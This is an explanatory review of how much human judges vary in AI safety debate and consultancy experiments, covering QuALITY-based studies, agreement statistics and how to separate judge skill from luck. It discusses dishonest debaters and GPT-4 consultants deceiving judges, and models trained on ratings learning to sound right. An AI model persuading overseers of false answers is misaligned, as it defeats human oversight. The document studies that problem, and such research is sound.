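# How much human judges differ in experiments on AI and human debate

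## Debate experiments and the ways judges can differ

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two debaters, who may be people or language models, argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. Researchers test it because they expect AI systems to answer questions that their human supervisors cannot check. A person who cannot check an answer may still be able to tell which of two arguments stands up to the other side's objections. Whether that works depends on the debaters, the questions and the judge, and human judges differ from one another.

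Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. A person can demonstrate some tasks, which an AI system can then learn by imitation. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In the hard cases, a person can neither demonstrate the task nor reliably judge the result, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Irving and colleagues suggested having a second AI system point out the flaw and letting the original system reply.

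Irving and colleagues described a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then reads the exchange and picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the Alaska agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that can be settled, rather than survey every fact about both places. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treated whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

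They also proved a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge is an algorithm limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks. If both sides play perfectly, debate lets that algorithm settle any question in PSPACE, a class that complexity theorists believe extends far beyond what the algorithm could answer alone. This judge always gives the same verdict on the same debate, which isn't guaranteed with human judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

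Differences between judges would also matter in practice. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates. Such a model learns from particular people, so if some people are easier to sway than others, the choice of judges affects which arguments the debaters learn to make.

### What the judge does, and the comparison with consultancy

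Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates with people in every role, and others with the language model GPT-4 as debater. The judge first reads the question and two possible answers and states how likely each one seems. Both debaters then submit opening statements at the same time. After that the judge comments or asks questions, gives updated probabilities that the debaters can see, and either calls for another round or stops. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stops at 90% on the right answer loses about 0.15 points, one who stops at 50% loses a full point, and one who stops at 90% on the wrong answer loses 3.3. Each verdict therefore includes the judge's confidence as well as their choice, and the judge's calibration is how closely that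 confidence matches how often they are right.

In the original proposal, judges would vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters also misread stories and make mistakes. They instead told judges to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. This is sensible with imperfect debaters, but it leaves more to each judge's discretion. When a false statement is exposed, one judge can treat it as a lie and another as a slip, and both are within the rules.

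Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and hired annotators as judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates lasted three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge could make a statement or ask a question after each round. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript and gave a confidence between 5% and 95%.

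An accuracy figure for debate means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. The judge does not know whether the consultant has the right answer. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice the text allowance of a single debater to keep the amount of argument equal, and Khan and colleagues did the same with their word limits. The protocol gain is the difference in judge accuracy between debate and a named comparison. With human debaters and consultants, Michael and colleagues measured judge accuracy of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy.

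Consultancy has a real-world counterpart in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a worst case of this. They acknowledge that the comparison is harsh, since an ordinary model would presumably argue for the right answer more than half the time. In the experiment, the consultant argues for the right answer exactly half the time so that a judge who knows nothing starts at 50% in both protocols.

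### QuALITY, and what "expert" means

Both experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Their task was to read whole texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and write questions that readers could not answer by skimming. Other readers then tested the questions, some with unlimited time and others with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the hurried readers answered wrongly.

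Debate experiments mostly use that hard subset and filter it further. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, kept only questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. They cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had rated the best distractor.

The debaters can read the story but the judge cannot, a set-up known as information asymmetry. The judge sees only the parts that debaters quote, and the software marks verbatim quotations so that the judge can trust them. This stands in for a future in which an AI system knows things that its supervisor does not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses the same set-up. Fiction suits these experiments because outside knowledge is nearly useless. In 91% of the human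 debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

In these experiments, "expert" therefore means only that a judge has access to the text, so a professor of literature who has not seen the story is a non-expert. Khan and colleagues add a naive judge, who sees the question and the two answers but no debate, to measure how often judges can guess correctly. Judges can also have partial access, as in experiments that Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022, where they had 90 seconds with the passage. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned enough from skimming to pay little attention to the debaters, and they decline to compare absolute accuracy between the two designs.

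Readers disagree even when they have full access. Pang and colleagues measured agreement among their unhurried readers with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and found a median of 0.71. The filtering described above removes many of the questions behind that disagreement, though probably not all. Debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues still rated some of the surviving questions as arguable or wrongly marked, so some apparent errors by judges are errors in the answer key. The researchers used those ratings to estimate that the highest accuracy a judge could expect was about 92.5%.

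### Agreement and spread

Two quantities can describe how much judges differ. Inter-judge agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same debate, so measuring it takes several judges per debate. Between-judge spread is how much accuracy or calibration varies from one judge to another. Measuring it takes many debates per judge, but the judges don't need to see the same ones.

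The spread in judges' accuracy and how often they disagree do not determine each other. Ten judges could all have an accuracy of exactly 84%, a spread of zero, and still disagree with one another on a quarter of the debates because they make mistakes on different ones.

Most debate experiments give each debate one judge, so they can report how much results vary across judges but not how often judges agree about the same debate. This is hard to avoid in interactive debates, because a judge's questions shape what the debaters write next, so a second judge given the same debate question produces a different debate. Michael and colleagues ran more than one debate on some questions to see how much outcomes varied within a question, but their results mix differences between judges with differences between debates. Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring agreement by collecting four to eight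 judgements per question under each protocol. Pooling those judgements raised accuracy, but the researchers left open whether it had smoothed out mistakes by judges or by debaters.

Some of the spread in judges' observed accuracy comes from chance. If a judge's true accuracy is 84%, their observed accuracy over 20 debates has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 20), or about 8 percentage points. A panel of equally accurate judges would therefore include some who scored in the low 70s and others who scored above 90%. At 100 debates each, the standard error falls to under 4 points. A chart of individual accuracies overstates the real differences between judges unless someone subtracts the variation expected from chance.

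For agreement, the simplest measure is percent agreement: the share of debates on which two judges give the same verdict. Two people tossing coins would score 50% on it when there are two answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each answer.

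Both measures also rise with accuracy, which makes raw figures easy to misread. Take two judges who are each right 84% of the time and whose errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is mistaken on the same debate. With two possible answers they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.7056 + 0.0256 ≈ 73%

Suppose also that the correct answer is equally often the first and the second option, and that the judges err equally often on each. Then each judge picks each option half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. In general, kappa for two independent judges of accuracy p is (2p − 1)². So two judges can have a moderately high kappa of 0.46 just because both are usually right, even if their ways of judging have nothing else in common.

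Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, faced the same problem when they compared people with image-recognition networks. For two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, they wrote the expected agreement as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which reduces to the calculation above when the accuracies are equal. Expected agreement rises as both accuracies approach 100%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of machine vision, gives the example of two independent observers who are each 95% accurate and therefore agree 90.5% of the time.

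Geirhos and colleagues used this expected agreement as the chance term in kappa and called the result error consistency. It depends only on whether each observer was right or wrong. Independent judges score 0 whatever their accuracy, whereas the ordinary kappa on verdicts gives the two 84% judges 0.46. A kappa from a debate experiment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline it uses. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that error consistency is undefined if both observers are perfect and cannot be high if their accuracies are far apart. A judge at 84% and another at 60% can agree on at most 76% of debates, even if the weaker judge is wrong every time the better one is, so their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.44.

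Agreement well above the level expected from independent errors suggests that judges are getting the same debates wrong. If the two judges with 84% accuracy agreed on 85% of debates instead of the 73% expected from independent errors, both would be wrong on 8.5% of debates instead of 2.6%.

Differences in difficulty between debates can produce this pattern even if the judges share no prejudice. If judges are right 95% of the time on four fifths of debates and 40% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is still 84%, and they agree on 83% of all debates even when their errors are independent within each group. The harder fifth might be debates in which the honest side argued badly. This is plausible for the QuALITY experiments, because Khan and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts in debates and attributed 67% of them at least partly to poor choice of quotations by the debater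 with the right answer. Any judge of such a debate would see the same poor quotations.

How much a panel of judges improves on a single judge depends on whether their errors are independent or shared. A majority vote of three independent judges, each with 84% accuracy, is right about 93% of the time. If the three always err together, the vote is right 84% of the time, the same as one judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable, and warns that this trend could compromise juries made up of models. Testing whether human juries have the same weakness requires several people to judge the same debate.

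### Persuadability

Accuracy can also hide a difference in the kind of mistake a judge makes. Persuadability is a judge's tendency to accept the answer argued for, separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy exposes it most clearly, because only one side speaks. Consider two invented judges:

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy with a right consultant | Accuracy with a wrong consultant | Average accuracy |
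|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 40% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The trusting judge and the neutral judge have the same average accuracy on a balanced set of consultancies, where the consultant is right half the time. But four fifths of the trusting judge's mistakes are falsehoods believed, while the neutral judge's mistakes are split evenly between believing falsehoods and rejecting truths. Their accuracy therefore differs when the set is not balanced. With a consultant who is right nine times in ten, the trusting judge is right 87% of the time and the neutral judge 75%. With a consultant who is wrong nine times in ten, the trusting judge drops to 63% and the neutral judge stays at 75%, so a supervisor worried about a deceptive AI system would want the neutral judge.

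If an experiment assigns consultancies at random, a trusting judge who draws more right consultants than wrong ones will score higher than the neutral judge by luck. Khan and colleagues deal with this by calculating each judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and averaging the two.

Persuadability also depends on who is arguing. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, and judges accepted its right answers only 74% of the time. Its arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing, which made judges suspicious of it in general. Persuadability is better thought of as a judge's tendency to believe a particular kind of speaker than as a fixed level of gullibility.

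A debate should cancel a judge's general tendency to believe whoever is speaking, because a judge who trusts both speakers equally favours neither. The trusting judge's figures can illustrate this. That judge accepts a right answer at odds of 9 to 1 and a wrong one at odds of 2 to 3. If these odds combine a trust factor t, which favours whatever the consultant argues, with an evidence factor e, which favours the truth, then t × e = 9 and t / e = 2/3, so t is about 2.4 and e about 3.7. In a debate, t applies to both speakers and cancels, leaving odds of 3.7 to 1 on the right answer, or 79% accuracy. The neutral judge has a t of 1 and an e of 3, and stays at 75%. The 79% figure only illustrates the cancelling and is not a forecast, because opponents in real debates also change e by bringing up evidence that a dishonest consultant would leave out.

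The error labels that Khan and colleagues assigned fit this reasoning. They attributed 14% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy partly to the judge going along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence, and recorded no such cases in debate. This is weak support, though, because they defined the label in terms of consultants.

A judge's trust cancels out only if it goes equally to both sides. A judge who tends to believe the first speaker, the longer speech or the more fluent one will still lean to one side after the opponent has replied. Experimenters guard against some of these biases. Michael and colleagues assigned answers to debaters at random, had each debater write an opening statement without seeing the other's, and showed the judge each round only after both speeches were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer. Khan and colleagues held both debaters to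 the same word limit and found that human judges, unlike language model judges, had very little bias towards either position. None of these measures removes the effect of a judge's prior beliefs about the subject, which favour one answer whoever argues for it. Such beliefs hardly arise in the QuALITY experiments, because the questions are about science-fiction stories, and Michael and colleagues list strong prior views among the things their experiment did not test.

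## Panels whose judges each saw many debates

In two of the QuALITY experiments, judges saw enough debates to be compared with one another. Both experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and their main model debater was GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo. One panel was mostly student debaters who also argued cases, while the other was made up of hired annotators who had passed a screening stage.

### Student debaters as judges

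Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team who had competed for at least a year. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. All 19 signed up both to debate and to judge, so the judges could also learn what it takes to defend a wrong answer. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, and a leaderboard encouraged them to try hard. Each person could judge only one question per story, because facts learned in one debate might have given away the answer in the next.

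Between February and August 2023 the panel completed 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. With GPT-4 as the speaker, they were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The gap between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good. The GPT-4 results do not differ significantly from the human ones.

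Individual judges varied around these averages. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Both had co-written the study and helped design its protocol, and they knew it better than the student judges did. Everyone in the top half of the panel was right at least 90% of the time.

Those two people noticeably raised the headline figure. An accuracy of 84% over 154 debates means about 130 correct verdicts. Without the pair's 36 correct verdicts, the rest of the panel was right in about 94 of 118 debates, or 80%. The comparison between protocols therefore depends on who judged each one, and the mix was uneven. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to their software in July. By then some students had left and others had joined, and some participants worked much faster than others. If the better judges heard a larger share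 of the debates than of the consultancies, debate would look better than it is.

To check this, Michael and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with one term for each judge's general skill and another for how much better or worse that judge did in a particular setting. Human debate still beat human consultancy after this adjustment (p = 0.0487), but a few different verdicts could have pushed the p-value above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

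They also checked whether judges tended to get some questions right and others wrong. If so, correctness should vary less among debates on the same question than across all debates, but its variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall. With an average of 1.45 debates per question, however, only a very strong effect would have been visible.

### How much of the spread is luck

The 154 human debates average about eight per judge. With so few, the standard error for a judge whose true accuracy is 84% rises to about 13 percentage points, so such a judge could easily score 71% or 97% by chance.

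Perfect records are also weak evidence that judges differ. A judge with 84% accuracy gets eight debates out of eight right about 25% of the time, so a panel of 19 equally good judges with eight debates each would include four or five with perfect scores. The finding about the top half of the panel is similarly weak evidence. Over ten debates, a score of at least 90% requires nine right answers, and about half of a panel of judges who all had 84% accuracy would reach it. With eight debates each, only about a quarter would, because they would need a perfect score. The result therefore depends heavily on how many debates each person heard.

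The run of 36 is harder to attribute to luck, because those two judges averaged 18 debates each. Two judges with 84% accuracy, chosen in advance, would have a probability of 0.84³⁶, or about 0.2%, of getting all 36 verdicts right. But these two are the best of 19, and picking the best two after seeing the results makes a long run more likely.

There were enough debates for at most eight judges to hear 18 each. If eight judges with 84% accuracy had done so, the chance that at least two of them would finish with a perfect record is roughly one in 25, rather than one in 500. That still suggests real skill. The pair's experience with the protocol is a separate reason to think they were better than average.

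The regression estimates more directly how much judges differ once luck is taken out. It measures skill in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right verdict. For human debate, the average is 1.8, or 86% accuracy, and the variance between judges is 0.2. A judge one standard deviation below average would be right 79% of the time, and one standard deviation above average, 90% of the time. The table converts the coefficients for all four settings in the same way, adding the variance in general skill to the variance specific to each setting.

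| Setting | Sessions | Observed accuracy | Judge one SD below average | Average judge | Judge one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 52% | 86% | 97% |

A judge of average skill can have an accuracy above the panel's observed accuracy because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. When skill varies widely, weak judges lower the overall figure more than strong judges can raise it.

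On these estimates, judges differ moderately in human debate and a great deal in GPT-4 consultancy, a contrast that Michael and colleagues found interesting. There are two reasons for caution. First, they used human debate as the reference category and fixed its setting-specific variance at zero, so no other setting could have come out with a smaller spread. Second, they give no margins of error for the variances, and GPT-4 consultancy had only about four sessions per judge, which is very little data for estimating how much 19 people differ.

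Michael and colleagues released a dataset from the experiment, and a permutation test would show whether the spread in human debate exceeds chance. The test requires only the judge and result of each of the 154 debates. A computer shuffles the results among the debates, keeping the number of debates per judge the same, and recalculates each judge's accuracy. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a spread as wide as the real one. The test also accounts for the two perfect judges having been singled out after the results were known, because the best pair in each shuffle is picked the same way.

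A positive result would show that some judges had better records than luck can explain, but not why. Those judges might have been assigned weaker dishonest debaters, or judged later in the year, when the honest debaters had more practice. Shuffling results only among debates from the same month, or with the same debaters, would rule out some of these explanations but leave less data to shuffle.

A negative result would mean even less. The regression implies a true standard deviation of about 5 or 6 points between judges in human debate. With eight debates per judge, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points. Variances add, so the two together would give about 14 points, which nobody could reliably distinguish from 13 with only 19 judges. On the same figures, only about 15% of the variance in the judges' observed accuracies would reflect real differences in skill,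 so a ranking of this panel by score would mostly reflect luck.

### What went wrong in the mistaken verdicts

Michael and colleagues also read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge got the answer wrong, and tagged each with one or more causes. The percentages they report for debate fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Several other causes lay with the judge:

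- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped the debate after a single round.
- In 17%, the judge misread or misinterpreted the question.
- In 8%, the judge switched sides and stopped immediately, which left nobody a chance to answer the new reasoning.

Attention and patience vary from person to person, so mistakes like these could make one judge worse than another. In this experiment, the judge alone decides when to end the debate. A cautious judge and a hasty one can therefore start with the same question and opening statements but end up judging debates of very different lengths.

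One of the published transcripts shows how much a verdict can depend on when the judge stops. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story called *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer and complained that the honest debater had not mentioned arms. The debater had, and said so indignantly in the next round. The judge apologised, moved to 60% on the right answer, and finished a round later at 99%. If this judge had stopped after the opening statements, the experiment would have recorded a wrong verdict caused by inattention and haste. The researchers chose this transcript because it shows debate working well, so it isn't typical. In a human consultancy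 on the same question, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge did not reach the right one.

Nine of the 24 wrong verdicts (38%) were tagged as inattention. The tags apply to debates rather than judges, so the published figures don't show whether nine judges each made one of these mistakes or two judges made them all. Michael and colleagues think further training could prevent many of these mistakes. They also suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind.

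### Annotators selected for agreement

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers at $35 an hour through Pareto, a platform that recruits annotators by referral. In the first week, each worker answered 24 easy practice questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, each answered 24 questions from the hard science-fiction set used in the main experiment, without seeing any correct answers. In both weeks, half of the sessions were debates and half were consultancies.

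The researchers then used the second week's work to reduce the panel from 30 to 21. They scored workers on how closely their answers matched the group's consensus, and rated their written explanations as high, medium or low in quality. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations were rated low. The two measures mostly picked out the same people.

The researchers deliberately did not use the correct answers to select workers, although they had them and it would have been simpler to keep the most accurate workers. Debate is meant for questions to which nobody has an answer key, so a selection method that needs one would be useless there. For the same reason, they never showed workers the correct answer to a hard question. They wanted to know whether judges could learn on easy questions with known answers and then handle hard questions without seeing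 the answers.

Agreement was a good substitute for accuracy. When Khan and colleagues looked at the correct answers after the selection, the two measures ranked the workers very similarly. To see why, suppose the consensus is right on 95% of questions and each worker's errors are independent of it. A worker with 90% accuracy will match the consensus 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the time, and a worker with 60% accuracy only 59% of the time. Removing the people who disagree most with the group therefore mostly removes the least accurate ones. It can also remove someone who is right when the group is wrong, but such cases are rare if the group is usually right.

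This measure differs from strict inter-judge agreement because the workers read different debates. The software generated a new transcript for every worker, even for the same question and protocol. In consultancy, it also assigned the consultant's answer at random each time, so two workers who disagreed about a question might have read arguments for opposite answers. A worker who by chance drew many consultants with wrong answers would appear to differ from the group for reasons unrelated to judgement. Khan and colleagues describe the measure in words and do not report an agreement statistic such as kappa for either the 30 workers or the 21 who stayed.

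Removing low scorers narrows the spread in later measurements. If skill among the 30 workers followed a bell curve and the filter measured it perfectly, removing the bottom nine would reduce the standard deviation of skill by 30%. The real filter was less exact, because a worker's accuracy over 24 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so some of the nine were probably unlucky. If luck accounted for half of the variance in the workers' scores, the reduction would be about 14%.

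The spread among the remaining 21 judges therefore understates how much unselected annotators differ. The average accuracy that Khan and colleagues report is also affected, because it excludes the weakest third of the panel. Those nine judges did not take part in the main experiment, so nobody knows how they would have done.

Weak judges may matter out of proportion to their number. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested language models as judges of debates about code and logic, and found that debate improved on the baselines when the judge was above a certain level of capability. It's unclear whether anything similar holds for people, and a panel chosen for its reliability is poorly suited to testing this.

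### Why judges differ more in consultancy

In the main experiment, each of the 21 judges received 47 questions over four weeks. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements, about 45 per judge, split almost equally between debate and consultancy. Judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. On a separate set of questions, with no arguments to read, they were right 60% of the time.

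Khan and colleagues then plotted each judge's accuracy under each protocol. Both accuracy and calibration varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. They traced the difference to sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, where the variance was very high. Judges varied about as much as they did in debate when the consultant argued for the right answer. Some judges had much better records than others against a wrong consultant, and may have been better at resisting one.

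That last qualification is needed because the researchers present the spread as a chart, without stating its range or comparing it with chance. Luck alone would produce the same pattern. Imagine 21 identical judges who are right in 88% of debates, in 90% of consultancies where the consultant has the right answer, and in 66% of those where the consultant has the wrong one. Their consultancy average is then 78%, as in the experiment. Each judge hears about 23 debates and 11 or 12 consultancies of each kind, which gives the following standard errors:

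| Sessions | Assumed accuracy | Spread expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 7 points |
| Consultancy, right answer | 90% | 9 points |
| Consultancy, wrong answer | 66% | 14 points |
| Consultancy, average of the two | 78% | 8 points |

Even identical judges' accuracy would vary most in sessions with a wrong consultant, because each judge has fewer of these sessions than debates and because chance variation is larger at 66% accuracy than near 90%. The overall figures for debate and consultancy differ by only about one or two points in this example, so a large difference on the chart would be hard to explain by chance.

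Khan and colleagues have more data that could help to separate skill from luck. Before the main experiment they ran seven smaller ones to refine their methods, which produced another 2,362 judgements. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in every experiment, although the researchers kept changing the models, prompts and word limits. Pooling all 3,315 judgements would give about 158 per judge and roughly halve the part of the spread that is due to luck, but the analysis would have to allow for the changes in debaters and consultants between experiments.

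There is also good reason to expect a real difference between the protocols. In debate, an opponent looks for the evidence that a dishonest speaker has left out, but in consultancy the judge has to get it from the speaker who is hiding it. Khan and colleagues tagged 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy as involving a judge's failure to do this, and Michael and colleagues tagged 52% of theirs. Some people are better than others at getting evidence out of a reluctant speaker.

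The judges at New York University shared techniques for questioning consultants. They learned to ask a consultant to extend a quotation in both directions, or to quote from parts of the story that had not come up. They described how the opposite answer might be true and made the consultant argue against it. When the consultant was GPT-4, they could also ask for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the right answer. A judge who used these techniques had a large advantage in consultancy, and would need them much less in a debate, where the opponent was doing the same work. This might explain why the spread between judges in the regression was widest in GPT-4 consultancy, but neither group of researchers measured whether judges who used the techniques were more accurate.

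The errors in debate also suggest that the judge mattered less in the second experiment. Khan and colleagues attributed 25% of wrong verdicts in debate partly to inattention and 5% to a misleading intuition, compared with 38% and 29% in the human debates at New York University. Debates in the second experiment always lasted three rounds, so no judge could end one too soon. The percentages don't show that the hired annotators were more careful than the students, because each group of researchers tagged its own transcripts using its own definitions. GPT-4-Turbo also often chose its quotations badly, which gave the honest side more ways to lose through no fault of the judge.

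The annotators also seem to have approached the task in much the same way. Of the 16 (out of 21) who filled in a questionnaire during the earlier experiments, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Judges who give most weight to the same verified quotations will tend to reach similar verdicts.

### Differences between questions

Khan and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 47 questions, each of which had about 20 judgements. Accuracy again varied less in debate than in consultancy, but the difference between the protocols was smaller than it was for judges. Debate seems to reduce differences between judges more than differences between questions.

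The error tags suggest a possible reason. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, compared with 5% in consultancy. An opponent can supply evidence that the judge would not have asked for, but only if the story contains a short passage that makes the point. When the answer depends on the tone of the whole story or on something the writer never states, there is no such passage to quote, so every judge has the same problem.

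The judges' errors were fairly close to independent, with perhaps some overlap on the harder questions. When Khan and colleagues pooled the judgements on each question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five judges with 88% accuracy and fully independent errors would be right 98.6% of the time. Difficult questions therefore do not seem to have caused most of the errors.

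A panel judging a single debate would probably gain less, because its judges would all read the same transcript and see the same bad quotations.

### GPT-4 as a second judge

Neither experiment had two people judge the same debate, but there was one attempt to compare human verdicts with a model's. Valentine, a co-author of the study by Khan and colleagues, wrote in an online forum comment that the researchers had given their GPT-4 judge the human debates and consultancies from New York University. The model was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies, and it also agreed with the human judges much more often. The result is not in the paper, and the comment contains no figures.

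Agreement rises with accuracy, though, and both people and GPT-4 were more accurate in debate. Khan and colleagues report that model judges were 76% accurate in debate and 54% in consultancy on their own transcripts. Human judges scored 84% and 74% on the transcripts from New York University. If GPT-4 did about as well on those transcripts as the model judges did on Khan's, and its errors were independent of the human judges' errors, it would agree with them on 68% of debates and 52% of consultancies. That 16-point gap could easily be described as "much higher", so the researchers would need to find a larger gap to show that debate also makes people and models judge alike.

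The transcripts also include the human judge's questions and comments, and judges often said which way they were leaning. Khan and colleagues removed the last of these comments when they used the debates to train a model judge, but Valentine does not mention whether they did so for this comparison. If they did not, GPT-4 could sometimes have read the human judge's opinion before giving its own.

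## Experiments with several judges on one debate

When several people judge the same text, researchers can measure directly how often they agree. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people. The speeches and ratings came from a 2021 study by Noam Slonim and colleagues at IBM, who were testing Project Debater, a system that competes against human debaters. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches. Automatic systems produced the other 479, some by joining arguments written by people and others with GPT-2, an early language model. The speeches average 614 words and cover 76 topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax".

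### Fifteen raters for each speech

The raters were online workers who did not know where each speech came from. They imagined themselves in the audience of a debate and rated how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic."

The raters did not agree much. Their weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, was 0.24. Slonim and colleagues attributed this to the subjective nature of the task rather than to careless raters, and they had some evidence. They had planted deliberately bad speeches to catch raters who weren't paying attention. The human experts' speeches also scored higher on average than the automatic ones. When the researchers read ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring speeches, the high-scoring ones were coherent and on topic, while the low-scoring ones were rambling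 or repetitive.

A low kappa between individuals is compatible with a reliable average. If 0.24 is roughly the correlation between two raters' scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between the average of 15 raters and the average of another 15:

(15 × 0.24) / (1 + 14 × 0.24) ≈ 0.83

One person's rating of a speech poorly predicts the next person's, but 15 ratings together give a fairly stable ranking.

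Sternlicht and colleagues then compared language models with people. They took pairs of raters who had at least 50 speeches in common, replaced one member of each pair with a model, and recalculated kappa. Several models agreed with the remaining person about as well as another person did, and one, Qwen-2.5-72B, agreed slightly better. They also used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.66. There is no equivalent figure for a single human rater, so this does not show whether GPT-4.1 ranks speeches better or worse than a typical person.

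The two measures can rank models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were spread across the scale more like the human ones, but it had a lower tau because it ranked the speeches less accurately. Strong models were also stricter than people. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches about 4, as the human raters did, but gave one set of GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. A strict rater and a lenient one can have a low kappa even if they put every speech in the same order. A debate judge only has to choose between two sides, so strictness doesn't affect the verdict, and people might agree on verdicts more often than a kappa of 0.24 suggests.

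This agreement, whatever its level, is about the quality of a speech, not its truth. Raters saw one speech for one side, with no reply, and a topic like fuel tax has no known correct answer. On this question, 15 people could all rightly give a high rating to a clear, well-organised speech for a false claim. The models whose ratings most closely followed human ratings also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that tidy structure may be part of the reason, but they had no human ratings of those speeches for comparison. If two copies of a model like GPT-4.1 debated each other, both sides would be equally polished, and a judge who relied on polish would have to guess which was right.

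### Votes among three judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had several people judge the same debate on questions with right answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about developments such as nuclear fusion or exascale computing. Each online participant read one debate and picked a statement before and after reading it. Participants first stated a general belief about the topic, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. The researchers call judges "grounded" if this belief was correct and "erroneous" if it was not.

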